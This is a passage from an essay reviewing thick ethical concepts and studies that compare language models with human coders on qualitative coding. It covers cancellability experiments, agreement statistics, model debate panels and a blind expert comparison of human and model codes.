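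Williams also thought that questioning a concept could make people lose it. He imagined an unreflective society that uses only thick concepts and has no general notion of good or bad. A member who asks whether the old practice is a good one is using a thin concept, and she may lose the thick one by asking. Väyrynen doubts that people lose concepts so easily, since they can keep a word and use it for a new purpose. Still, an interview that asks people to reflect on their values, as moral graph elicitation does, may record something other than the concept they had before the interview.

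### How firmly the evaluation sticks

Until recently, philosophers settled such matters by relying on their own sense of what sounds contradictory. In *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, Willemsen and Reuter (2021) asked other people, using a standard linguistic test called cancellability. Someone who says "Zoe ate some of the cookies" suggests that Zoe left a few, but can cancel the suggestion by adding that she may have eaten them all. Someone who calls a man a bachelor can't cancel the information that he is unmarried, because that is part of what the word means. If "rude" only suggests condemnation, speakers should be able to cancel that suggestion too.

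Willemsen and Reuter recruited 868 native English speakers online, dropped 89 who failed a short training exercise on the word "contradict", and divided the rest into seven groups. Each group read one type of sentence, in which a speaker said something and then took part of it back. Participants rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). The thick terms were six negative adjectives, such as "cruel" and "selfish", and six positive ones, such as "honest" and "generous". In some groups the terms described a person's behaviour, and in others a person's character.

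| What the speaker took back | Example | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the word's meaning | It's a couch, but not furniture | 7.33 |
| Evaluation in a negative term, behaviour | Her behaviour was rude, but nothing negative meant | 7.29 |
| Evaluation in a negative term, character | She is rude, but nothing negative meant | 7.21 |
| Evaluation in a positive term, character | She is friendly, but nothing positive meant | 6.22 |
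| Evaluation in a positive term, behaviour | Her behaviour was friendly, but nothing positive meant | 5.98 |
| A suggestion that words usually carry | Some of the cookies, but perhaps all | 3.04 |
| A suggestion that depends on the occasion | The chocolate is good value, but no need to buy it | 2.70 |

Across positive and negative terms, the thick terms scored only 0.6 to 0.7 points below the couch example but at least 3.6 points above the cookies example. The evaluation in a thick term therefore behaves much more like part of the meaning than like a suggestion, and Willemsen and Reuter conclude that their data favour the view that it is part of the meaning.

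The result is compatible with both separabilism and inseparabilism, since both can say that the evaluation is part of the meaning. Low ratings, however, could have refuted inseparabilism by showing that the evaluation is easy to separate. *Thick Ethical Concepts* adds that people can suspend an evaluation less bluntly. For example, it sounds much less contradictory to say that, whether or not Isolde is chaste, her restraint makes her no better. Bianca Cepollaro, replying to a later summary of the work, points out that each camp can treat the half of the result that suits it as basic and explain away the other half.

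The choice of words is a bigger limitation for coding across communities. Willemsen and Reuter left out terms whose evaluation many people reject, including those tied to religion and sexual morality. This made the experiment cleaner, but it excluded words like "chaste", which an outsider is most likely to get wrong. The study also included no outsiders, since every participant was a native speaker judging familiar English words.

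The gap between positive and negative terms surprised philosophers, who had assumed that thick concepts all work alike. It appeared in every matched pair of adjectives. "Cruel" behaviour scored 8.05, whereas "honest" behaviour scored 5.12, near the middle of the scale, with answers spread widely. One explanation is that people can easily think of someone being too honest, or honest when kindness mattered more, but struggle to think of someone being too cruel. However, the gap also appeared when the adjectives described character, where such exceptions are harder to find. Another explanation is that a speaker who calls someone cruel and then claims to have meant nothing by it may do real harm, so listeners are less willing to let her take it back. Willemsen and Reuter favoured this second explanation in an earlier version of the study, *Separability and the Effect of Valence* (2020), but by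 2021 they regarded it as untested.

Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022), in *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, then found the same gap for the thin terms "good" and "bad", which suggests that it concerns praise and blame generally. *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026), a study of English, Dutch and Italian, combined the cancellability test with word-completion and word-association data and found no reliable difference between positive and negative thick terms. The gap is therefore less certain than it seemed in 2021. Coders still have reason to be careful with positive words, because Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, describe uses in which a positive moral term expresses hardly any praise and marks an act as unremarkable.

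A coder can also infer less from a thick term than one might expect about what the speaker wants done. In *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy*, Willemsen reports a study with Judith Martens in which a speaker called Jim's act cruel but denied saying that he should have acted differently. Participants rated this as less contradictory than taking back an ordinary suggestion. A mother who calls a school's rules cruel is almost certainly condemning them, but she may not be asking anyone to change them.

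### "Modesty" in two communities

Suppose a researcher interviews parents in two religious communities about what they hope their children will become. Parents in both say "modest" and give long sleeves and a quiet manner as examples. The researcher defines the code as "restraint in dress and behaviour". This definition works well until the parents discuss less typical cases.

| Case | First community | Second community |
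|---|---|---|
| A bride wears a costly embroidered dress that covers her from neck to ankle. | Immodest | Modest |
| A man swims at a public beach in small, faded trunks. | Modest | Immodest |
| A man tells the whole congregation about his failings as a husband. | Modest | Immodest |

In the first community, being modest means not seeking admiration. In the second, it means keeping private what belongs at home, including one's body and marriage. Long sleeves count as modest under both concepts, but the two differ about what is modest at the beach. The researcher could not have predicted these answers from the neutral definition, because it describes typical cases but not why people care about them.

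Once she works this out, she can write two better definitions, and a separabilist would say this proves separabilism right. But suppose a junior doctor in the first community spots a mistake in a patient's treatment and stays silent because speaking up would impress his seniors. He isn't seeking admiration, yet the parents call him timid, not modest. If the researcher adds "unless something important is at stake" to the definition, a coder has to know what the community considers important. Elstein and Hurka's analysis would lead us to expect this gap. A definition can state the point of a concept, but someone has to supply the community's judgments about what matters. The most practical way is to include members' own verdicts on difficult cases.

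### What a model learns from usage

A language model's training data contains the word "modest" in an enormous number of sentences, including many in which people praise, mock or argue about modesty. The model has therefore had access to people's evaluations as well as to neutral descriptions, so it differs from McDowell's outsider even when the researcher gives it only a definition. If shapelessness holds, definitions fail to capture the concept, but a system trained on usage might still apply it correctly to new cases.

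Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue on theoretical grounds that models do this. On their account, a child learns "fairness" by connecting the word with norms, effort and reward, and a model builds comparable connections from how words occur together. They recommend treating a model's odd moral verdicts as possible evidence about society before correcting them as errors. For example, if a model doesn't classify "helping a friend spread fake news" as wrong, it may have picked up a moral outlook that some people hold.

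Others doubt that text is enough. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Stevan Harnad's comparison with someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, who never gets from the words to anything outside them. The book describes the field as deeply divided over whether models understand what they read. Models still draw many inferences that depend on unstated evaluation, such as that a colleague praised only for punctuality may not be highly regarded. For coding, this ability matters more than whether the model understands, because a researcher needs it to sort new cases as the community would and can check whether it does.

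Such a success would not refute McDowell, because the model's answers alone would not show how it succeeded. It might have found a neutral pattern that philosophers missed, which would count against shapelessness, or it might have learned to track the evaluations themselves, somewhat as Williams's ethnographer does.

Asking the model to define "modesty" is a poor substitute for checking its answers. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that people misunderstand concepts in structured ways, so a person who can define a haiku can usually recognize one too. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, a perfect definition is much weaker evidence of how a model will code than of how a person will.

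The more practical worry is that a model learns a word from many communities at once. Williams's ethnographer learns it from one community, whose members correct her, whereas a model learns "modest" from preachers, fashion retailers, critics of dress codes and people describing their salaries. Pock and colleagues accept that this mixture contradicts itself, and treat the diversity as a strength. It is less helpful to a researcher who wants one particular community's concept, because the model may apply whichever usage was most common in its training text, or a blend that none of the communities would recognize. Giving the model a written definition may not correct this, as Dunivin found with the code "Academic Repute".

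*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models it tested, including GPT-5, prioritize moral concerns that centre on individuals in their default moral talk, which resembles a liberal profile. A concept that protects the household's privacy or honours God fits that profile badly, so models may misread it in a liberal direction. But default talk is weak evidence of this, since a model might moralize like a liberal and still report a conservative community's judgments accurately when asked.

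Few studies directly test language models on thick terms, and the closest ones each examine something slightly different. In the same eight-model study, models arranged fifteen ethical concepts along three dimensions of their own choosing. Some separated positive concepts from negative ones, and others separated personal character from justice between people. The results show that models organize moral vocabulary differently from one another, but the task did not require them to apply any of the words to a case.

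*An experimental and computational study of thick terms* (2022) found that the words that appear near a thick term in large collections of text predict how easily people can cancel its evaluation. How pleasant or unpleasant the term feels also predicts this. A model could therefore learn at least some of what makes a term thick from text.

However, a word's pleasantness alone does not reliably show whether it is evaluative. Baumgartner (2022), in *Why are reckless socks not (more of) a thing?*, tried to separate evaluative adjectives from others in about 18,000 sentences from Reddit. The classifier used the emotional tone of the adjective paired with the target, as in "generous and friendly", and whether the phrase described something living. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common class. Part of the difficulty is that a word like "homeless" has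 strongly negative associations but does not condemn anyone. The classifier was a simple statistical formula, so its score is weak evidence of what a current language model could do.

To test this directly with the modesty cases, researchers could ask members of both communities to judge several hundred new situations, then have a model predict their verdicts from three kinds of prompt: the neutral definition, a definition that states the point of the concept, and a sample of members' own talk about modesty. Simple separabilism predicts that a good neutral definition will do about as well as the sample of talk. McDowell's argument predicts that it will fall behind as the cases become less typical. If the model does well for the first community with all three prompts and badly for the second, that would also suggest that the training text represented the first community's usage better.

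## Agreement studies: models measured against human coders

That experiment would need members of both communities as judges. Most researchers who have evaluated models as coders have instead compared them with human coders. People code a set of passages, usually with a codebook, and discuss their differences until they agree on one set of labels. A model codes the same passages, and the researchers calculate how closely its labels match, typically using kappa or Jaccard similarity.

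Researchers often call the agreed labels a gold standard, although they are only the judgment of a few people. A careful study therefore also measures how well people who had no part in setting the standard match it. A kappa of 0.5 is a poor result for a model if these people reach 0.9, but if they also reach 0.5, the model is doing about as well as can reasonably be expected.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

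In 2023, Xiao and colleagues compared GPT-3 with expert coders on two linguistic tasks and got a kappa of 0.61 on one and 0.38 on the other. *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis*, from the same year, used GPT-3.5 on 19 coding tasks. The results were good on many tasks but no better than random on others.

Dunivin (2025), in *Scaling hermeneutics*, doubts even the good results, because they rest on a statistic called Gwet's AC1. Like kappa, AC1 corrects for chance, but it estimates chance differently and gives much more credit for passages that both coders leave blank. Take the earlier example in which a human and a model agreed on 85 of 100 passages about whether "dignity" applied. The human used the code for 15% of the passages and the model for 20%, which averages 17.5%. AC1 estimates chance agreement from that average:

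chance = 2 × 0.175 × (1 − 0.175) ≈ 0.29

AC1 = (0.85 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29) ≈ 0.79

Kappa for the same table was 0.48. Using AC1 can be justified, since kappa can be low for rare codes even when coders agree on most cases. But a reader who overlooks which statistic a study used could mistake a middling coder for an excellent one.

Dunivin tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 232 *New York Times* passages about W. E. B. Du Bois, which averaged 94 words. GPT-4 reached a kappa of at least 0.60 on eight of the nine codes and passed 0.75 on three. GPT-3.5, the previous generation, averaged only 0.34 with the same prompts. GPT-4 averaged 0.68 when each prompt contained a single code and 0.60 when it received the whole codebook at once.

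Dunivin calls this performance equivalent to a human's. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could follow a difficult codebook, but most of the nine codes record who said or did what. One applies when a passage mentions a specific academic work, and another when it mentions something lasting named after Du Bois. Neither requires the kind of judgment that "dignity" or "modesty" does. Dunivin also keeps people in charge of developing the codebook, and concedes that researchers who hand over the coding lose the familiarity that comes from applying the codes themselves, as well as the discussions about what ambiguous passages mean.

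### A focus group that people also found hard to code

Later studies of messier material have often produced much lower kappas, for people as well as models. *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (Hill, Dahil and colleagues, 2026) used the transcript of one focus group, in which seven people with experience of long-term health conditions spent about two hours discussing a proposed AI tool for recommending physical activity. People in a group finish one another's thoughts and wander off the subject, so the meaning of a remark depends more on what others have just said than it does in an interview.

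A panel of three researchers wrote ten codes and agreed on where they applied in a transcript. Two other analysts and three AI systems then coded the same transcript without seeing the panel's labels. The systems were ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT, a set of prompts for doing qualitative coding with ChatGPT. In a separate inductive task, all five developed their own codes, and the researchers rated from 1 to 5 how well these captured the panel's 14 inductive codes.

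| Coder | Agreement with panel | Kappa | Share of the panel's labels found | Inductive rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human analyst 1 | 91.7% | 0.25 | 28% | 3.64 |
| Human analyst 2 | 93.8% | 0.42 | 41% | 4.07 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 93.5% | 0.31 | 27% | 4.07 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 93.8% | 0.35 | 31% | 3.64 |
| QualiGPT | 93.3% | 0.34 | 33% | 3.93 |
| Imaginary coder who applies no codes | 92.2% | 0 | 0% | – |

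The last row isn't part of the study. It follows from the panel having applied each code to only 7.8% of the segments on average. A coder who applied no codes at all would have had higher raw agreement with the panel than the first analyst did, so the first column means little.

All three systems were "non-inferior" to the analysts at deductive coding, meaning that a statistical test ruled out their being worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, here 0.03 on AC1. The result is sound, but it compares the systems with two analysts who each missed most of what the panel recorded. The analysts may have done the task badly, or the panel's reading may have been only one of several reasonable ones. The panel's first two members agreed with a kappa of 0.93, but that doesn't settle the question, because the second member reviewed the first one's labels instead of starting from a clean transcript.

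Agreement also varied between codes, which the averages don't show. The systems agreed with the panel much more than the analysts did on how people and AI interact in healthcare (mean kappa of 0.50 against 0.11). They agreed with it less than the analysts did on privacy (0.45 against 0.64), and almost not at all on patients' involvement in designing the tool (0.02 against 0.15). These figures are rough because each depends on a handful of passages.

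### Codes that nobody supplied in advance

On the inductive task, only ChatGPT-5 passed the test of non-inferiority, although Claude 4 Sonnet's mean rating tied with the first analyst's. The test had little power with only 14 codes to compare, and Claude's ratings varied more. Claude got full marks on four of the panel's codes but the lowest possible mark on the fragmentation of care, which the panel considered prominent in the transcript.

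The analysts and the models also worded their codes differently. Both coded the participants' wish for personal treatment, but the analysts wrote codes such as "patients as individuals", while the models tended to describe a fault in the design of the health system. When a participant asked whether the tool could adapt to conditions that come and go, the models turned the question into a requirement for flexible programmes, and only one analyst gave it a distinct code. The models also mentioned AI in codes for remarks that had little to do with it. Hill and colleagues suggest that this technical slant may be useful for policy research. It would, however, seriously distort a study of what patients care about.

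They also checked the quotations that the systems gave as evidence for their inductive codes. The error rate depended heavily on what they counted.

| What counts as an error | ChatGPT-5 | QualiGPT | Claude 4 Sonnet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The quotation is absent from the transcript or doesn't support the code | 0% | 3.6% | 0% | 1.2% |
| As above, or the system coded a researcher's words | 2.9% | 12.7% | 10.1% | 8.6% |
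| As above, or the quotation fits only partly | 8.8% | 18.2% | 10.1% | 12.4% |

A paper could accurately report either 1.2% or 12.4%. Hill and colleagues treat the invented or irrelevant quotations as the gravest problem and the coding of researchers' words as a failure to follow instructions. For research on values, coding researchers' words could be just as bad, because a facilitator's suggestion might end up in the results as something the community cares about. Deleting the facilitators' turns beforehand would prevent this but remove some context. The check didn't cover the human analysts, so there is no human error rate to compare with these figures.

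Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues (2025), in *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding*, compared people with six small models that anyone can download: Llama 3, Falcon, Mistral, Vicuna, Gemma and TinyLlama. They trained the first five further on coded quotations, many from interviews about values and social expectations, and gave TinyLlama worked examples. Three experts wrote a short code for each of 15 sentences and judged how hard the sentence was to code. They then rated one another's codes, the models' codes and the reference codes from 1 to 5.

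The models generally got higher ratings on the easy sentences, and the people did better on the difficult ones, which tended to be longer. One easy sentence was about asking a voice assistant about the weather, and its reference code was "weather". Models wrote codes such as "weather forecast", while the experts wrote "functional usage", "device feature" and "voice command". Parfenova and colleagues conclude that the experts overcomplicated it, and one expert admitted to a habit of overinterpreting. But in a study of how people use voice assistants, "functional usage" is arguably the better code, because it describes how the assistant is used.

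The study used only fifteen sentences, and the people who wrote the human codes also did the rating. The largest model had only eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The more lasting finding is that some models came closer to the reference codes than the experts did but got lower ratings, while the experts often preferred human codes that departed from the reference. The experts also agreed little among themselves, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure like kappa that can handle more than two coders) of only 0.2.

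Scoring inductive codes by their closeness to a reference is unfair to coders who notice something new. *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* addresses this by sorting GPT-4o's inductive codes into agreement, reasonable alternative and not reasonable. The "reasonable alternative" category credits defensible readings that the three human coders didn't have, although someone still has to decide which readings are reasonable.

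### Students, experts and models on moralizing

The choice of human coders can matter as much as the choice of statistic. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) covers German passages that use a moral value to support a demand. Telling people to give up meat because animals suffer is an explicit case. Saying that women still earn less than men although the constitution guarantees equality is an implicit one, because the reader has to infer the demand for equal pay. A neutral report of research on child poverty does not count, even though it mentions a moral problem.

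Two student assistants, three experts from the project and five models judged the same 150 passages using the same detailed instructions. The models were Llama 4 Scout, Cohere's Command A, Mistral Small 3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The students found moralizing in 23 to 24% of the passages, the experts in 38% on average, and the models in 59%. In the corpus's own labels, which were produced through several rounds of review, the figure was 49%. The models therefore found moralizing about two and a half times as often as the students but only about a fifth more often than the corpus labels, so how much they appear to overdetect it depends on which human judgments are used as the standard.

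Becker and colleagues attribute the gap between students and experts to familiarity with the project, whose definition of moralizing is broader than the everyday one. If so, the students may have applied the concept as most German speakers would, rather than carelessly, and a study of ordinary speakers' values might do better to use the students' judgment.

On individual passages, the students agreed with the models more often than the experts did, even though the overall share of passages they labelled moralizing was further from the models' share. One possible reason is that students and models both relied on overt signs. Of the passages that nearly all the people and models agreed were moralizing, 90% contained at least five moral words, compared with only a quarter of those they agreed were neutral. Words such as "should" and "must" showed a similar pattern. Many of the models' false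 alarms came from words like "duty" and "responsibility" in neutral descriptions or quotations, and most of their misses came from unstated demands. Some disagreements were borderline cases that people could reasonably have decided either way, and these made up a larger share of false alarms for the better models.

Models also had trouble locating the moral values themselves. When asked to mark the phrases that expressed moral values, no model had an F1 score above 0.22, even with credit for partial overlap. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of human labels that a model finds with the share of its own labels that are right. The scores understate the models' ability, because people and models may mark slightly different stretches of text for the same value. When the models instead stated the demands in words, two annotators rated their statements 4.27 out of 5 on average.

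### What predicts disagreement

Abstract codes are harder for models to apply. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, Tajik and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of GPT-4 on three educational datasets in which kappa exceeded 0.70 for 25 of 34 codes, but the model had difficulty with abstract or poorly defined codes. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that a code's clarity, concreteness and objectivity predicted GPT-4's performance better than the size of the codebook did.

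Models also have trouble with unstated meaning. In the focus group, they recognized peer support when a participant spoke of connecting with local people who had the same condition, but they seldom inferred it from how participants treated one another. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research*, a review, includes a comparison in which ChatGPT-4o and Gemini quickly found recurring patterns but often missed emotional nuance. Models can do well on simpler decisions about sensitive material. In another study in the same review, Llama 3 was 84% accurate when deciding whether codes applied to psychosocial-autopsy interviews, which investigate the circumstances of a person's death, usually by suicide. It processed 38 interviews in eight days, while the human analysis took four months.

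Agreement also depends on the size of the task, which can mean the number of codes, the length of their definitions or the length of the passage. Liu and colleagues report that models usually agree well with people on yes-or-no decisions and short lists, but that results vary widely when there are 10 to 30 codes. Even trained people struggle with more complex schemes. Dunivin got better results by presenting one code at a time, which suggests a partial remedy, though it requires running the model once for every code.

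Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, tested how the length of definitions and excerpts affected GPT-4o mini's accuracy. They used five codes each from classroom dialogue, human rights cases, medical abstracts and people's comments on music. The model was more accurate with short definitions and short excerpts. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (Salgado, Kendall and colleagues, 2026) cites work with a similar result, in which accuracy fell as documents grew longer.

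Shorter definitions and interview excerpts are not always better. In Kim and Mitchell's example, the short definition is the European Convention's ban on torture, and the long one is its right to a fair trial, which includes several separate guarantees. They tried to adjust for the difficulty of the wording, but a complicated concept may need a long definition. The definition of "modest" in the invented religious communities became longer because the short one misclassified cases. Cutting up an interview could also separate the mother's remark about the word "boy" from her hope for an office job, which the remark explains.

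Kim and Mitchell also found that accuracy fell when the codebook and the text differed in how specialized their vocabulary was. They measured specialization only by how rare the words are in ordinary English, but the difference roughly captures how far an analyst's terms are from an interviewee's. By that reasoning, "not being talked down to" should be easier for a model to apply to the mother's words than a heading like "status recognition".

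Value codes tend to have several of these features. They are abstract, depend on what speakers leave unsaid, and may rest on evidence spread over a long story. Average results from agreement studies therefore probably overstate how well models agree with human coders on values. Newer models may narrow the gap, since Salgado and colleagues cite evidence that later versions agree better with human coders. But a low score on a value code is not always due to a weakness in the model, because the human analysts in the focus group also did badly on several of the codes that required inference.

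### Whether more model coders help

Human teams use more than one coder because a second person may catch what the first one missed, and researchers have tried to get the same benefit from models. Suppose three coders each code 80% of passages correctly. Their majority vote will be correct for about 90% of passages (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2) if they make mistakes independently, but for only 80% if they all make the same mistakes.

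Models often make the same mistakes because they learned from similar text. When Becker and colleagues combined their five models by majority vote, the result was better than most of the models but worse than Command A alone. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users push them, uses six model coders from three companies to get more variety, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. A code counts if at least three of the six assign it, and each must supply an exact quotation. The researchers also compare the panel with human coders separately for each code, so a good average cannot hide a code that the models consistently misapply.

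Discussion might improve on voting if one model's better reasoning could change another's answer. Borchers and colleagues tested this with six open models, from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. Two copies of a model applied eight codes to 579 segments of online mathematics tutoring and discussed any differences. If they still disagreed, a third copy decided. The researchers varied each model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, and gave the coders personas such as "bold" or "empathetic".

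Across 77,273 coding decisions, discussion did not reliably help. For DeepSeek R1, consensus matched the human labels 90.0% of the time and a single coder 89.9%. For Llama 3.2, consensus lowered agreement with the human labels from 85.5% to 81.6%. Of 432 narrower comparisons by model, code, persona and temperature, 70 showed a statistically reliable difference, and a single coder did better in 65 of those. The other five all involved OpenHermes and the code for feedback that guides the student. Pairing different personas slowed agreement in four of the six models without making the final codes more accurate.

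This is strong evidence against assuming that a simulated team is better, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that raw agreement favors coders who apply few codes. The human coders applied each code to about 8% of segments on average, so a coder who never applied any would have matched about 92% of the decisions, more than any of the six models did. A discussion that led models to add codes could therefore look harmful even if many of the additions were right. The second weakness is that some of the discussions had little content. Of 900 conversation turns from OpenHermes, only about 80 contained a reason.

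Kim and Mitchell's two GPT-4o mini coders gave reasons. They coded independently, debated their differences for up to three rounds, wrote a new rule whenever they reached agreement, and then recoded everything. The coders agreed almost completely, with kappa always above 0.85, but their F1 scores against the human labels ranged from 0.31 to 0.89. High agreement between two copies of one model therefore doesn't show that either is right. Average accuracy was 0.60 where the coders disagreed or couldn't decide, so disagreement is still useful for identifying passages a person should check.

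Kim and Mitchell's oddest result is that the final coding was more accurate when debates were longer and more of them ended without agreement. They think that arguing over borderline cases clarifies where a code stops applying. That may be so, but the result is a correlation. If a code is easy, the models will already agree on the simple passages and debate only the hardest ones. Accuracy would then be high and few debates would end in agreement, even if the debates had no effect. The transcripts also show little inquiry, as the models restated their positions, often politely, and asked each other far fewer questions than people do.

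Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer*, had more success assigning perspectives instead of personalities. One model develops codes from an interview, and three reviewers revise them separately. The first uses mainly concepts from theory, the second stays close to the speaker's words, and the third looks for ways to address the problem. For a remark about colleagues who point fingers whenever they find a bug, the three might produce the codes "absence of psychological safety", "finger-pointing when bugs are found" and "need for blame-free post-mortem process".

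When GPT-5 coded interviews with software professionals, 23.6% of its original codes matched a human code. Asking it to revise its work without a perspective raised this to 32.3%. Revising from the theoretical and practical perspectives raised it to 44.4% and 46.9%, so these gains didn't come only from making a second attempt. The perspective closest to the speakers' words reached only 28.2%, but its codes covered 88.2% of the human codebook, up from 70.6% before revision.

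It's less clear that the added element is better interpretation. A program counted two codes as a match if their wording was similar enough, using a lenient threshold of 0.4 for cosine similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. Merging specific observations under broader headings can raise the match rate simply because the human codes were broad too. Revision also made the codes less varied. By the program's measure, 25.9% of the original codes were distinct from one another, compared with 11 to 18% with the perspectives. The best perspective also differed between models and datasets, so a researcher with no human codes for comparison wouldn't know which to choose.

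A cheaper option is verification, in which a model checks its own codes or another model's before the researcher accepts them. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ahtisham and colleagues in which verification raised kappa by 58% over unverified coding. This gain is relative, so a kappa of 0.30 would rise to about 0.47, which is still only moderate agreement. Even so, it suggests that a second pass can help when the model has a definite task, and that the poor results from simulated discussion don't rule out every use of a second model.

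### What agreement cannot show

When a model and a human coder disagree, kappa falls by the same amount whichever of them is wrong. They may also agree only because the model has learned the coders' shared habits of reading from text by similar people. Using a different statistic doesn't solve this, because AC1, kappa and Jaccard similarity are all calculated from the same two sets of labels. Liu and colleagues therefore had an expert judge codes from people and models without knowing which were which.

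A model can also agree closely with human coders overall while making most of its mistakes on one group of speakers. Comparisons between groups may then be wrong. Ashwin and colleagues investigated this risk in interviews with Rohingya refugees.

Researchers who use reflexive thematic analysis would reject this study design because they value differences between readings. A model scores lower if it picks out something the team overlooked, even though a model that reproduces the team's labels perfectly adds no new reading. These researchers can still use agreement to check routine tasks, such as finding every mention of a hospital, but not to judge whether an interpretation is worthwhile.

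None of these comparisons used the speakers' own judgment as the standard either. The healthcare focus group study measured the two analysts and ChatGPT-5 against the panel, though the seven participants could have said whether the panel, the analysts or ChatGPT-5 had understood them best.

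## Blind comparison: an expert judges codes without knowing their source

In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (July 2026), Liu and colleagues had people and models code the same material. They then showed an outside expert pairs of results without saying who or what had produced them, rather than treating the human labels as the standard.

Liu and colleagues used 2,560 messages that schoolteachers and other educators had sent to an AI platform. The codebook had 72 codes for topics such as grading, lesson planning and special education, and a message could have several. Three coders with backgrounds in education practised together for three rounds, discussed borderline cases and wrote the definitions. They then coded separately, and about 285 messages went to all three to measure their agreement. Five models used the same definitions: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5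 and the much older GPT-4o.

The models did badly on the usual measure, Jaccard similarity, which averaged 0.52 between two people but only 0.30 between a person and a model.

The expert, whom the study calls the verifier, had a doctorate in education, had taught in schools and had taken no part in the coding. For each of 855 pairs, the verifier read a message and two sets of codes in random order, then chose one set, both or neither. In 555 pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The verifier chose only one set in 515 of these, picking the human set 265 times (51.5%) and the model's set 250 times (48.5%), a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.537).

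This doesn't prove that people and models coded equally well. The 95% confidence interval for the human share runs from 47.0% to 55.9%, so a modest preference either way is possible. The verifier could also have been choosing the better of two poor sets, although they answered "neither" for only 27 of the 855 pairs.

The even split also depends on which models took part.

| Model | Jaccard with human coders | Decided pairs won against people | 95% interval |
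|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% | 49–69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% | 48–68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% | 39–59% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% | 30–50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% | 28–47% |

GPT-4o and Haiku won 39% of their decided pairs, while the other models won 55% of theirs. GPT-4o left 40.7% of messages without any code, compared with 2.2% for the human coders, so it was almost doing a different task.

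The table also qualifies the paper's title. The three models that agreed most with people won more often than the two that agreed least. Agreement therefore separated strong models from weak ones reasonably well, but it failed to show whether a strong model was worse than a person.

### The Bradley-Terry ranking

A win rate against people ignores how good each opponent was, and it leaves out the pairs in which two models or two people faced each other. To use all 801 decided pairs, Liu and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which turns the results of many one-against-one contests into a single ranking, much as chess ratings do. It works like this:

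1. Give each of the eight coders (three people and five models) a score, unknown at first.
2. Assume that the chance of one coder beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are *a* and *b*, the first coder wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%.
3. Find the scores that make the verifier's actual choices most probable. A win over a strong coder therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one.
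4. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the choices to see how much the scores vary by chance.

Claude Opus came first with +0.351, and the best human coder came second with +0.288. The gap of 0.063 implies that Opus would win about 52% of contests between them, which is practically a tie. Gemini Flash and GPT-5.5 ranked above the other two people, and Haiku ranked below all three people. GPT-4o came last with −0.524, and Opus would be expected to beat it 71% of the time. GPT-4o had done slightly better than Haiku against people, but the ranking also counts their results against other models.

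A careless choice of model can reduce the quality of the coding more than using a model instead of a person does. But the results for separate codes suggest that quality varies from code to code, which a single score doesn't show.

### Preferences code by code

For each code, Liu and colleagues took the pairs in which only one set contained it and counted how often the verifier preferred that set. They call this endorsement.

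| Code | Agreement (Jaccard) | Endorsed when a model applied it | Endorsed when a person applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Education (IEP) | 0.53, person and model | 64% | 64% |
| ELA Skills Development | 0.48, two people | 61% | 30% |
| Entire Lesson Planning | 0.50, two people | 56% | 32% |
| Unit Planning | 0.56, two people | 79% | 0 of 3 cases |
| Inquiry and Deep Questions | 0.15, person and model | 65% | 23% |
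| Tiered Scaffolding | low, person and model | 27% | 86% |
| Generate Summative Assessments | low, person and model | 21% | 75% |

Special education is simple to code because teachers tend to name an IEP, the individual plan for a student with a disability, which leaves a coder little to infer. People and models mostly agreed, and where they didn't, the verifier endorsed people's and models' codes equally often.

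The human coders agreed with one another fairly well on English language arts (ELA) skills and the two planning codes, but the verifier usually preferred how the models applied these codes. Researchers normally treat agreement between human coders as a sign that they are right.

People and models had low agreement on the remaining codes. The verifier preferred the models' coding on twelve of these, including Inquiry and Deep Questions, and the human coding on fifteen. One of the fifteen was Tiered Scaffolding, which means giving students different amounts of support according to their level. Liu and colleagues attribute the human advantage to the need to infer a teacher's unstated purpose. For example, a coder has to work out whether a quiz is meant to grade students at the end of a unit or to help them along the way.

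Value codes such as "dignity" would probably have low agreement too, for the same reason. If the teaching results carry over, a low Jaccard score on such a code would be weak evidence about whether the person or the model had read the passage better. This inference is by analogy, because none of the 72 codes records what someone values.

### How people can agree and still lose

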